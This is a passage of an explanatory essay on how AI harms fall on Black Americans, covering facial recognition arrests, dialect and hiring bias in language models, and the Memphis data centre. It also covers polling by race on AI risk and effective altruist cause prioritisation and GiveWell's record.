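The software is one likely cause. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms. Many wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing two photos. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable racial difference when searching a database, so the problem isn't inevitable. Mugshot databases are another likely cause. If Black people are overrepresented in them, an innocent Black person is more likely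 to turn up as a lookalike, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

These arrests are well established, and most of the known victims are Black. No one knows how common they are, because police often don't disclose that they used the software, and a person who pleads guilty to avoid a trial may never learn that it was used. Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

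*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, often comes up in this argument, but what it tested was whether commercial software could tell men from women in photos of 1,270 parliamentarians. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to 1.5%. The public audit had apparently achieved a lot in about a year, which counts against the view that work on present harms isn't tractable.

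### Language models and African American English

Early language models produced openly racist text. Rolling Stone India reports that GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, completed a sentence about a white man's work with "a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor" and one about a Black man's with "a pimp for 15 years". Companies have since trained their models not to produce such text.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), tested whether racial prejudice in language models had gone or was only better hidden. They gave five models, including GPT-4, pairs of texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about each writer without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial with no other information about the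 defendant, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard American English. When asked to sentence a murderer, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American English and 22.8% for speakers of standard American English. The larger models made mostly positive statements about Black people when asked directly, and training on human feedback had done little to reduce the hidden prejudice.

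Chatbot training may add to the problem. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns which ones people prefer. The models were on average about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American English, and they tended to favour answers in standard English even when the user had written in dialect.

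The effect of dialect on these models is well established. Courts do not let chatbots sentence defendants, though, and the practical harm depends on how employers, schools and police use the models. Both studies also tested models that companies have since replaced, and the effect could be quite different in size in the best current systems. Anyone with access to a new model could resolve this uncertainty cheaply by rerunning Hofmann's test.

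### Hiring, loans and health care

Charlotte Burrows calls automated hiring systems "gatekeepers" in *Our Tech, Our Future* (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Experiments on such systems usually send them the same résumé under different names. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in 2024 with three language models that rank documents. White-sounding names did better in 85% of their tests and Black-sounding names in 9%. These percentages count a small advantage the same as a large one.

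In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly varied names and details. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men got lower ones. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

Another 2025 experiment, reported in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* by Adam Karvonen and a co-author, found bias in the opposite direction. When the researchers added realistic details to the models' instructions, such as a description of the company and a demand for only the top candidates, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Names can clearly influence these systems, but whether Black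 applicants are disadvantaged overall depends on the model and the instructions.

Human recruiters discriminate too. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fake applications to large American companies. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, about the size of the gap An and colleagues found in software. An equally biased program could do more harm than a biased recruiter, because many employers may use the same program, whereas an applicant rejected by one recruiter can try another. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, has been suing the software company Workday since 2023, saying that its tools helped to reject him for more than 100 jobs. In 2025 a judge let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants nationwide.

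Testing such systems for bias has become a political fight. The Clayman Institute's panel discussed a Colorado measure that would have required companies to test AI used in decisions about hiring, housing and health care. Elon Musk's xAI sued, the Justice Department joined the suit, and legislators then substantially weakened the measure.

Claims about lending can overstate a real racial gap. Stanford HAI mentions a lawsuit accusing Navy Federal, the largest American credit union, of denying loans to 52% of Black borrowers and 23% of white ones. These rates aren't adjusted for income, debt or credit history. Stanford HAI also says AI lending systems are 80% likely to reject Black Americans. The number appears to come from a 2021 investigation by *The Markup*, which found that lenders were 80% *more* likely to reject Black mortgage applicants than similar white ones. If lenders rejected 10%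 of those white applicants, they would reject 18% of the Black applicants. This is still a serious gap, although *The Markup* couldn't see applicants' credit scores, and lenders said this omission explained the result.

The landmark study in health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm's scores understated how sick Black patients were. Removing this bias would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Like Noble's mortgage lenders, the designers hadn't used race.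 The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Since May 2025, a federal rule has required most American health providers to make reasonable efforts to keep such tools from discriminating.

The newer tools are language models, and their errors follow a more complicated pattern. Mahmud Omar and colleagues, in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or gay, and advanced scans more often for rich patients. This is unequal care, since too much treatment can also be harmful, but it differs from the simple neglect that Obermeyer found. The cases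 were written descriptions, and a doctor might have overruled the model.

### Data centres

Critics most often cite the case of southwest Memphis, where xAI opened a huge data centre in 2024 near Boxtown, a neighbourhood founded by formerly enslaved people. The Spokesman-Recorder (2025) reports that xAI brought in methane-burning turbines without the proper permits, that 18 facilities already released toxins in the area, and that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the data centre rose by 79%. Rogers-Wright links to a July 2026 Reuters report that pollution from xAI's unpermitted power project harms Black communities most.

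The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the people nearby are mostly Black. How much the emissions affect their health is less certain. The 79% figure is the increase in the highest nitrogen dioxide readings around the site, which University of Tennessee researchers took from satellite data. It doesn't mean that people in Boxtown breathe 79% more nitrogen dioxide on an ordinary day. Tests that the city of Memphis commissioned in 2025 found no dangerous levels, but they didn't measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

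The Spokesman-Recorder also reports that Boxtown's cancer rate is four times the national average. This figure probably comes from a 2013 study by Chunrong Jia and Jeffery Foran, who measured toxic chemicals in the air of southwest Memphis and estimated the cancer risk from breathing them, but didn't count cases. The figure is a good reason not to add pollution there, but it doesn't measure the data centre's effects, because xAI arrived eleven years after the study.

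Most data centres don't run on their own gas turbines. Paudel, writing for the Greenlining Institute, a racial-justice organisation, describes the more common complaints, which are heavy water use, diesel generators that can aggravate asthma, and public subsidies that bring very few permanent jobs. The Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities* (2026) stresses the fossil fuels used to generate much of the electricity. The pollution from burning them may come from a power plant far from the data centre, so a map of data centres can leave out many of the people who breathe it.

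Many critics go further and say companies choose Black areas for data centres. TheGrio (2026) says the centres are "seemingly being deliberately erected" in Black and poor communities. Black Agenda Report describes a proposal for nine data centres in Colleton County, South Carolina, made after the developers failed to build a similar campus in a mostly white county in Georgia. The move would fit a search for people with less power to object. But Colleton County as a whole is also mostly white, so the racial contrast depends on whether one looks at the county or at the people living beside the site.

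The wider figures on where data centres are located are mixed. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), data centres in California, Texas and Illinois cluster in places with heavy environmental burdens, and nearly a third of California's are in the state's most polluted neighbourhoods. If "most polluted" means the worst quarter, that is only somewhat more than the 25% expected by chance. Virginia has more data centres than any other state but fewer of them in heavily burdened communities, and its biggest cluster is in Loudoun County, one of the richest counties in the country. Environmental burden scores also usually combine pollution with poverty and ill health, so they can't isolate race.

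A proper test of whether developers target Black neighbourhoods would compare the places they chose with other places they could have chosen. Suppose that 12% of a state's neighbourhoods are mostly Black, but 24% of its data centres are in such neighbourhoods. If developers need a large industrial plot near a high-voltage line, and 22% of the neighbourhoods with such plots are mostly Black, then the location of suitable land explains ten of the twelve extra percentage points, leaving two for race or anything else. The comparison should also account for land prices, local incomes, fibre-optic cables, water and tax breaks, and use population data from the time of the decision, in case people moved later. The result can also depend on the radius used, because the population within one mile of a data centre can be very different from the population within five.

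Redlining and racist zoning, however, helped decide where industrial land and cheap housing are. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, Michael Akinwumi compares data centres with the interstate highways, which planners often drove through Black neighbourhoods. Controlling for zoning and land prices removes this history from the result. Those controls make sense when testing whether a developer picked a site because of race, but not when measuring whether Black people bear more of the pollution. The empty Electrolux factory that xAI moved into in Memphis is a good non-racial reason to build there quickly, but it doesn't explain why so much industry was already next to Boxtown.

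Black communities can therefore bear an unfair share of the damage from data centres even if no developer targeted them. There is good evidence of an unequal burden in Memphis, and it is plausible in several states, but nobody has yet shown racial targeting across the country. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the NAACP, the largest American civil rights organisation, has begun taking legal steps over data centres with the Southern Environmental Law Center and Earthjustice. Lawsuits could help settle whether developers targeted Black communities, because a court can make a developer disclose which sites it rejected and why.

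## Do Black Americans see AI risk differently from effective altruists?

In June 2026, 79% of Black likely voters and 85% of white likely voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it (AIPI, *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). These figures are evidence against the view that runaway AI is a worry of rich white men. They don't refute the milder criticism that effective altruists give this worry too much weight, since a person can fear losing control of AI and still care more about wrongful arrests.

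The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters online, 185 of them Black. It gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample but none for Black respondents alone. A simple random sample of 185 people would have a margin of about 7 points. Weighting the answers to match the electorate widens AIPI's overall margin by about a third, and if it widens the margin for Black respondents by the same proportion, that margin is nearly 10 points. A difference of less than about 10 points between Black and white respondents could therefore easily be due to chance.

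| Position | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should address it | 85% | 79% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 84% | 75% |
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 89% | 79% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than have no regulation | 64% | 54% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than require safety measures | 22% | 23% |
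| Advanced models should go through a formal safety review | 70% | 50% |
| Government, rather than companies, should lead on safety standards | 67% | 41% |
| No new data centres in my community, rather than data centres and no AI rules | 59% | 46% |
| Somewhat or mostly concerned about AI | 62% | 36% |

Respondents saw the first three statements without any counter-argument. People tend to agree with statements in polls, so real support is probably lower. In the two questions about a ban, support depended heavily on the alternative offered. More than half of Black respondents chose a ban over no regulation, but fewer than a quarter chose a ban over safety rules.

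The widest gaps among the policy questions in the table concern who should regulate AI. Black respondents split almost evenly between government-led standards (41%) and company-led standards (40%), while white respondents preferred government-led standards by more than three to one. Distrust of the Trump administration probably doesn't fully explain these gaps. The question about safety reviews mentioned White House officials, and 88% of Black respondents disapproved of the president, but 94% of Democrats also disapproved of him, and 64% of them still supported the reviews.

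Age explains a little more of the gap. Black respondents were younger than average, and younger people were much less likely to support safety reviews. If Black respondents had answered like everyone else their age, about 61% would have supported the reviews, instead of 50%. Careless answering could also contribute, since people who click at random on a web survey pull every result towards an even split. But 79% of Black respondents asked for an off switch, and that share would have been lower if a third of them had clicked at random, even if all the others had wanted one. The highest rate of random clicking compatible with that result would explain only about eleven of the twenty points between Black and white support for reviews.

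Some of the gap is therefore probably real. An organisation that wants federal testing of AI models may find Black voters harder to persuade than white ones, even when they accept that AI is dangerous.

### Less gloomy, and less sure

The Pew Research Center has better data on general attitudes, because it recruits its panel at random instead of relying on people who sign up for web surveys. It questioned 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of Black adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 43% of white adults. If about 12% of the sample was Black, the figure for Black adults comes from about 600 people and has a margin of error of at least 4 points, so the difference is probably real but not large.

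But the same share of Black and white adults, 15%, expected a positive effect. Black adults were more likely to be unsure, especially about what AI would do to them personally (27%, compared with 18% of white adults). More than half of Black adults thought AI was advancing too fast, as did about six in ten or more of the white, Hispanic and Asian adults.

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found something similar. In *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), 47% of Black respondents were optimistic about the future development of AI and 33% were pessimistic. White respondents with degrees were almost evenly divided, at 46% to 44%. Among all respondents, 44% were optimistic about AI's future development but only 18% were optimistic about its long-term impact on society, so neither number is a reliable measure of how hopeful people are. The comparison between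 races is safer because everyone answered the same question.

In all three polls, Black Americans were somewhat less negative about AI than white Americans. Critics of effective altruism who write as though Black communities experience AI mainly as a threat describe the views of some activists in those communities more accurately than those of the average member.

Many Black Americans already use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Black adults used chatbots, about the same as the 46% of white adults, and that Black adults were more likely to get news (18% against 10%) and emotional support (15% against 7%) from them. Six in 10 Black teenagers use AI for schoolwork, compared with about half of white teenagers, according to a Pew survey that Dallas Weekly reported. This is some evidence against the fear that Black students will be the last to get AI, though the newspaper suggests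 they may be using it because they get less help from their schools. Using a free chatbot also doesn't show that someone has access to the best models or to jobs in the industry.

### Bias, policing, data centres and jobs

Black and white Americans differ more clearly on questions about discrimination. In a survey published in 2023, Pew asked people who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem whether AI would make it better or worse. Capital B, a news outlet for Black readers, reported that 47% of the Black respondents expected an improvement, compared with 54% of the white respondents. One in five Black respondents expected AI to make the bias worse, a larger share than in any other group, but more than twice as many expected it to help.

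Black and white Americans differ more sharply over policing. In a 2019 Pew survey, about six in ten white adults trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with just over four in ten Black adults. The public didn't yet know about the Detroit arrests, so the answers could well be different now. Still, they fit the critics' argument that people notice a danger sooner when it is likely to affect them.

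Data centres fit that argument less well. AIPI found that 46% of Black respondents would keep new ones out of their community, compared with 59% of white respondents, while 34% of Black respondents weren't sure. When the choice was between no data centres and data centres with safety rules and help for displaced workers, 29% of Black respondents chose none. The sample is small, but there is no sign in it that Black voters nationally are more opposed to data centres than white voters.

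That does not mean the people of Boxtown are content with the turbines. A national sample of 185 Black voters may include no one who lives near a large data centre, and most respondents were answering a hypothetical question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans opposed a local data centre by 65% to 24%. When the pollsters offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise, but the list did not include air pollution, the main complaint in Memphis.

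Good figures by race are scarcer on jobs. Seventy percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but its tables on AI divide people by party, sex, education, age and income, not race. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Most of the public apparently wants both the far-reaching danger and the everyday one addressed.

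### Extinction

The polls that directly cover extinction are the least informative about race. YouGov (2025) found in June 2025 that 43% of 1,112 adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, up from 37% in March, but gave no figures by race. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that a year later 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction because of AI likely, but the poll's full breakdown is available only to paying subscribers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) breaks down its survey of AI attitudes by party, age and use of AI. The 79% of Black voters who saw a serious risk of losing control can't be used as a figure for extinction, because a company could lose control of a system that then wrecked a power grid without killing anyone.

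Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still left AI out of their top two. Effective altruists differ most from the general public in how they act on the risk, since many people believe AI could kill everyone but few change careers over it.

Answers about how likely extinction is are hard to compare with answers about how concerned people are. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 published AI researchers for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. Someone who gave that answer would have to tell Jain's pollsters that extinction was unlikely, but could honestly tell YouGov that they were very concerned. That researcher would then look calmer than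 the average voter in Jain's poll and more frightened in YouGov's.

Grace's respondents are AI researchers in general, and people who work on AI safety tend to be more pessimistic. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave median estimates of 20% to 30% for the chance of an existential catastrophe, depending on how he described it. That survey is small and old, and more worried people may have been more likely to answer.

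Effective altruists don't all put AI first, either. The EA Survey, unlike the other surveys, asks how much priority various causes should get. In 2020 global poverty was still the most popular single cause, though the most engaged members leaned more towards AI and other long-term risks. A large majority of the researchers Grace surveyed also thought that AI's potential to worsen economic inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern.

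Existing polls mix up disagreements about facts with disagreements about priorities. A pollster could settle the matter by giving several hundred Black Americans and a similar number of effective altruists the same list of harms, including wrongful arrests, lost jobs, pollution and extinction. Each person would estimate how likely each harm is, then divide a fixed budget among the harms. The estimates would show whether the groups disagree about the facts, and the budgets would show whether they disagree about priorities.

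### What Black organisations want

Black civil-rights organisations have mostly concentrated on present harms. The NAACP has campaigned over data centres and, in late 2025, called for bias audits and community oversight of AI in health care. The National Urban League's *Lewis Latimer Plan for Digital Equity and Inclusion* (2021), which predates ChatGPT, aims to get Black households online and Black workers into technology jobs. A 2017 analysis by the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a Washington think tank that focuses on Black communities, found that over a quarter of Black workers were in just 30 occupations at high risk from automation. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law backs the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require companies to test algorithms for discrimination.

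Extinction isn't a theme of any of this work, although the organisations may have addressed it elsewhere. Their priorities are good evidence of what they think their members need from them. They are much weaker evidence that their leaders consider catastrophic risk imaginary, since an organisation that exists to fight discrimination isn't an obvious one to campaign about runaway AI.

Black leaders have opposed threats to all of humanity before. In *African Americans Against the Bomb* (2015), the historian Vincent Intondi describes how W. E. B. Du Bois, Bayard Rustin and Martin Luther King Jr. campaigned against nuclear weapons as part of the struggle for racial equality. In 1959 Rustin joined a protest in Africa against French nuclear tests in the Sahara. King said that milk at an integrated lunch counter was no good if it had radioactive strontium in it. They had an advantage that AI-safety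 campaigners lack, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities and the tests were poisoning people. But their example suggests that a movement can oppose a global danger and a racial injustice together when it can show how the two are connected.

Some prominent Black Americans have already sided with AI-safety advocates. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and the musician will.i.am signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, organised the statement. Black media have also reported the danger seriously. *Ex-Anthropic And OpenAI Researcher Warns That AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (Gowdy, 2026), AfroTech's story on Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, quotes the company's head of alignment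 science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Gowdy concludes that even the slightest possibility of losing control helps explain the calls for attention.

### Black researchers in AI safety

Several Black researchers work on questions that matter in both AI safety and AI ethics. Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American computer scientist, helped write the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which classes both biased decisions and loss of control as malfunctions of AI. There is also a network called Black in AI Safety and Ethics.

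Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the paper for the Congressional Black Caucus, has also questioned safety researchers' worry that a model may suddenly gain a dangerous ability that nobody predicted. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Koyejo and two colleagues argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right to earn a point. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its score goes from about 3% (0.5⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵), which looks like a sudden leap. A safety researcher of any background could accept this technical objection, and it leaves open whether a steadily improving model will become dangerous.

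Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped retest commercial face-analysis software, has criticised the AI safety field's methods in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, written with Roel Dobbe. They examined real incidents and found that the field's standard vocabulary described only some of what had gone wrong. They argued that researchers also had to study the people and institutions around the machine to explain the rest. The Detroit arrests are a good example of what this approach would catch, because a software error led to a night in jail after officers skipped the alibi check.

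Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan researcher who founded the ILINA Program to bring Africans into work on global catastrophic risks, criticizes the field for a different reason. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), he and his colleagues accept that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe, but object that AI governance researchers have looked almost entirely at the United States, China and Europe and treated everyone else as bystanders. They argue that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence over how the world governs AI, and so could help to prevent a catastrophe.

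## How does effective altruist reasoning rank these harms, and who benefits from its giving?

In principle, cause prioritisation lets effective altruists weigh a wrongful arrest in Detroit against a case of malaria in Niger or human extinction. The arithmetic is simple, and people disagree mostly about which numbers to use and whether anyone should compare such harms numerically at all.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

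The movement's shorthand for a promising cause is "important, neglected, and tractable", as Olvera notes. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised a version that turns the three words into a formula:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing the resources devoted to it by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, which is much larger if the field has $1,000 than if it has $1 billion. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out.

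The formula splits one hard question into three easier ones. A charity evaluator with good trials can skip it and estimate the cost of each result directly. It is most useful for causes without trials, but people have to guess the inputs for those causes. Even a problem that does great harm can rank low if it already has plenty of money or nobody knows how to fix it.

### Three ways to spend $1 million

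Suppose a donor can give $1 million to malaria nets, prison reform in one American state, or work to prevent AI from causing human extinction. The numbers below are illustrative and measure the benefit of each option in "good years", meaning years lived in health and freedom.

In the malaria region, 10,000 young children die each year, and saving one gives 60 good years. Charities already spend $20 million there. The state holds 50,000 prisoners, who each lose half a good year for every year in prison. A reform would last ten years, and campaigners there spend $10 million. For AI, the example uses a 5% chance of catastrophe, the median answer in Katja Grace's survey of researchers. If the eight billion people alive would otherwise have 40 good years each, the expected loss is 16 billion good years. The field already spends $1 billion.

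| $1 million for | Good years per 1% of the problem solved | % solved per 1% more money | Increase in money | Good years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 6,000 | 0.4 | 5% | 12,000 |
| Prison reform | 2,500 | 0.04 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Preventing extinction | 160 million | 0.01 | 0.1% | 160,000 |

The malaria result is 200 children's lives saved at $5,000 each. This cost is realistic, since GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 to $5,500 for the four charities it recommends most highly.

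The AI result depends on the 0.01, which looks cautious because it means another $1 billion would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.95%. If the money lowered it only to about 4.996%, AI work would tie with malaria nets, and nobody can measure the difference between those two outcomes. The figure could also be negative, since more money for safety research could raise the risk if the research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. The 5% matters too, because AI work would also tie with nets if the true risk were a little under 0.4%. Researchers can at least use the behaviour of current systems to argue about the size of the risk, but they have hardly any evidence of how much a given grant reduces it.

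The example leaves out future generations. If a longtermist counted ten times as many good years, the figure for AI would be 1.6 million, and the effect needed for a tie would fall to a tenth. Many critics distrust this kind of reasoning because a large enough stake can outweigh any doubt about whether the work achieves anything.

A donor who cared only about Black people would still rank the three causes in the same order. Nearly all the children the nets save would be Black. About a third of American prisoners are Black, as are roughly one in six people in the world, so Black people would gain about 330 good years from prison reform and 27,000 from the AI work. The order would change for a donor who cared only about Black Americans, who would gain nothing from the nets, 330 good years from prison reform and perhaps 800 from the AI work. Prison reform would come first for that donor if the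 AI work were only a third as effective as assumed.

Work on AI's present harms can rank surprisingly high by this method. If $1,000 spent on malaria nets buys 12 good years, a $200,000 audit of a hospital algorithm would match the nets by giving 2,400 sick patients one good year each. Hospitals use such algorithms on millions of patients, and Ziad Obermeyer's study led to a large correction in one of them, so a gain of that size is plausible. Preventing wrongful arrests ranks much lower. If facial recognition had actually led to 800 wrongful arrests, a hundred times the eight that *The Washington Post* found, and each took away half a good year, preventing all of them would save 400 good years. Malaria nets could provide as many for about $33,000.

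### If injustice counts for more

Many people will find that last figure absurdly low, because a wrongful arrest is an injustice as well as a bad experience. A donor could respect this intuition by giving more weight to a good year lost to injustice than to one lost to disease. In the example, prison reform would match malaria nets if the donor gave such a year 12 times the weight, and would match AI work only at 160 times.

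The donor must then decide which harms are unjust. The philosopher Thomas Pogge has argued for decades that rich countries help keep poor ones poor through the trade and patent rules they impose. If he is right, many malaria deaths are also injustices, and nets again rank above prison reform. An AI catastrophe would also be unjust if a few companies had gambled with everyone's lives without their consent. Giving extra weight to injustice therefore helps prison reform only if the donor counts a narrower kind of injustice.

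A better argument for that donor is that Americans are responsible for American police and prisons because their taxes fund them. Someone whose leaking pipe is flooding the neighbour's flat has to fix it, even if the plumber's fee could save a life abroad. On this view, Americans have an obligation to Robert Williams that they can't meet by buying nets. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism is compatible with this, since it is about using resources to do good and a member could meet such obligations first. But the formula doesn't include them, so a funder that relies on it alone will tend to overlook them.

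### Open Philanthropy and American prisons

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, faced a real version of this choice. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union, to run a programme aimed at reducing imprisonment in the United States. By 2019 the foundation was having doubts, which Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, set out in a post called *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

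Berger reasoned that if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to a person's income, it is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. A grant for American policy therefore had to produce $100 of benefits for typical Americans per dollar spent to match giving that dollar to a very poor person. GiveWell had come to think that its best charities did roughly ten times as much good as giving cash, which raised the threshold to about $1,000. By Berger's rough estimates, the foundation's American grants could often reach $100 but would struggle to reach $1,000.

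In 2021 the foundation turned the programme into an independent organisation, Just Impact, led by Cockburn, and gave it $50 million in starting funds. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who has often criticised the movement from within, estimated the foundation's total spending on criminal justice at about $200 million. He thought most of it would have done more good elsewhere.

The programme is strong evidence against the charge that the movement's biggest funder never noticed what American institutions do to Black people. $200 million is a lot even compared with the $330 million the foundation had given to AI work by 2023. But the funder left when it calculated that its money would do more good elsewhere, and a campaigner for prison reform could reasonably conclude that it is an unreliable ally. The charities that had set the higher bar, though, mostly save the lives of children in Africa.

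Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the general principle of moving money between funds until an extra dollar does about the same good in each. The foundation applies this principle within causes and only "sometimes" across them. It also divides its budget among different moral outlooks, so AI doesn't get the whole budget even if it comes out far ahead in a calculation like the one above.

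### GiveWell's record

Defenders of the movement often say that it has saved 340,000 lives, mostly those of young children in poor countries. That figure is an outdated GiveWell estimate. GiveWell estimated that the $1.15 billion it directed to its current top charities from 2009 to 2023 would save about 270,000 lives, and GiveWell (2025) added 74,000 for its 2024 grants. In its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell expects its 2025 grants to save another 86,000. Its estimate of the total, updated in October 2026, is now over 430,000 (GiveWell 2019).

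These are forecasts. Nobody can identify the children who would have died, so GiveWell takes the effects found in trials and adjusts them for local death rates, costs and what other funders would have done. For example, it recently made its largest grant, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The grant should pay for about 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks people there would have received about half of them anyway. The true effect could be smaller if mosquitoes resist the insecticide or if GiveWell is wrong about other funders' plans. Even if GiveWell has overestimated by a factor of two, the total is still more than 200,000 lives.

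GiveWell doesn't give the African share of the 430,000 lives, but a reasonable guess is at least nine in ten. According to GiveWell (2026), the World Health Organization's African region had 95% of the world's malaria deaths in 2024, and about three quarters of the dead there were under five. In 2025, 39% of GiveWell's money went to malaria programmes, and 26 of the 32 countries with GiveWell-funded programmes were in Africa. Nigeria had the most grants and India the second most, but much of the Indian money goes on iron supplements, which mainly prevent anaemia rather than deaths.

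GiveWell's 2025 giving also included 25 grants, worth about $53 million, to fill gaps left by American cuts to foreign aid. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay about a drowning child helped to inspire the movement, uses the contrast to answer the Trump administration in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He says that the movement has done more to save lives in the Global South than those attacking it. This is a good argument against the administration, but it mostly doesn't address the complaint of critics such as Gebru or Noble, which concerns AI.

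The movement also compares well with other philanthropy. According to Giving USA, the standard annual estimate, about 6% of American charitable giving in 2024 went to international causes. Churches, universities and hospitals received much of the rest. Some of that money helps Black Americans, but it would have to be remarkably effective to save as many Black lives per dollar as a malaria charity. Impartial giving therefore very probably helps Black people worldwide more than most philanthropy does, though this is probably not true for Black Americans now that the criminal-justice programme has gone.

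### Where the money goes, and where members would send it

Spending on catastrophic risk has grown quickly. Lucas Moore (2026), who works for Giving What We Can, estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that organisations following the movement's principles moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The share for catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI, rose from about 20% to 30%. At Coefficient Giving, grants for technical AI safety more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million.

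Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey gave AI risks a top or near-top rating, and about as many did so for global health and poverty. Preventing pandemics came next at 62%, and mental health came last at 19%. Respondents rated AI the single top cause slightly more often than global health and poverty. Ballan's summary doesn't list racism, prisons or biased algorithms among the causes.

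| | All organisations, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Members' preferred split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health (members: all near-term human causes) | 50% | 35% | 36.6% |
| Catastrophic risks (members: longtermist causes) | 30% | 50% | 35.0% |
| Animals | 10% | 10% | 24.3% |
| Climate and other | 10% | 5% | 10.0% |

These figures are rough. Moore used an AI model to sort the spending, and the members' shares add up to about 106%. Moore also appears to count what donors gave to GiveWell in 2025, which was much more than GiveWell paid out. If Moore had counted the money paid out instead, the global-health share would be a little under half.

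Even so, the movement seems to spend more of its money on poor people alive today than its members would choose, and much less on animals. Highly engaged members would shift more money away from near-term human causes, giving them only 29.6% and longtermist causes 38.9%. Engagement predicted these preferences far better than demographics did. Women and non-binary respondents cared only slightly more than men about poverty, climate change and mental health. Recruiting different people might therefore change the agenda less than critics expect, unless the newcomers also changed what committed members come to believe.

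### Does effective altruism mostly fund itself?

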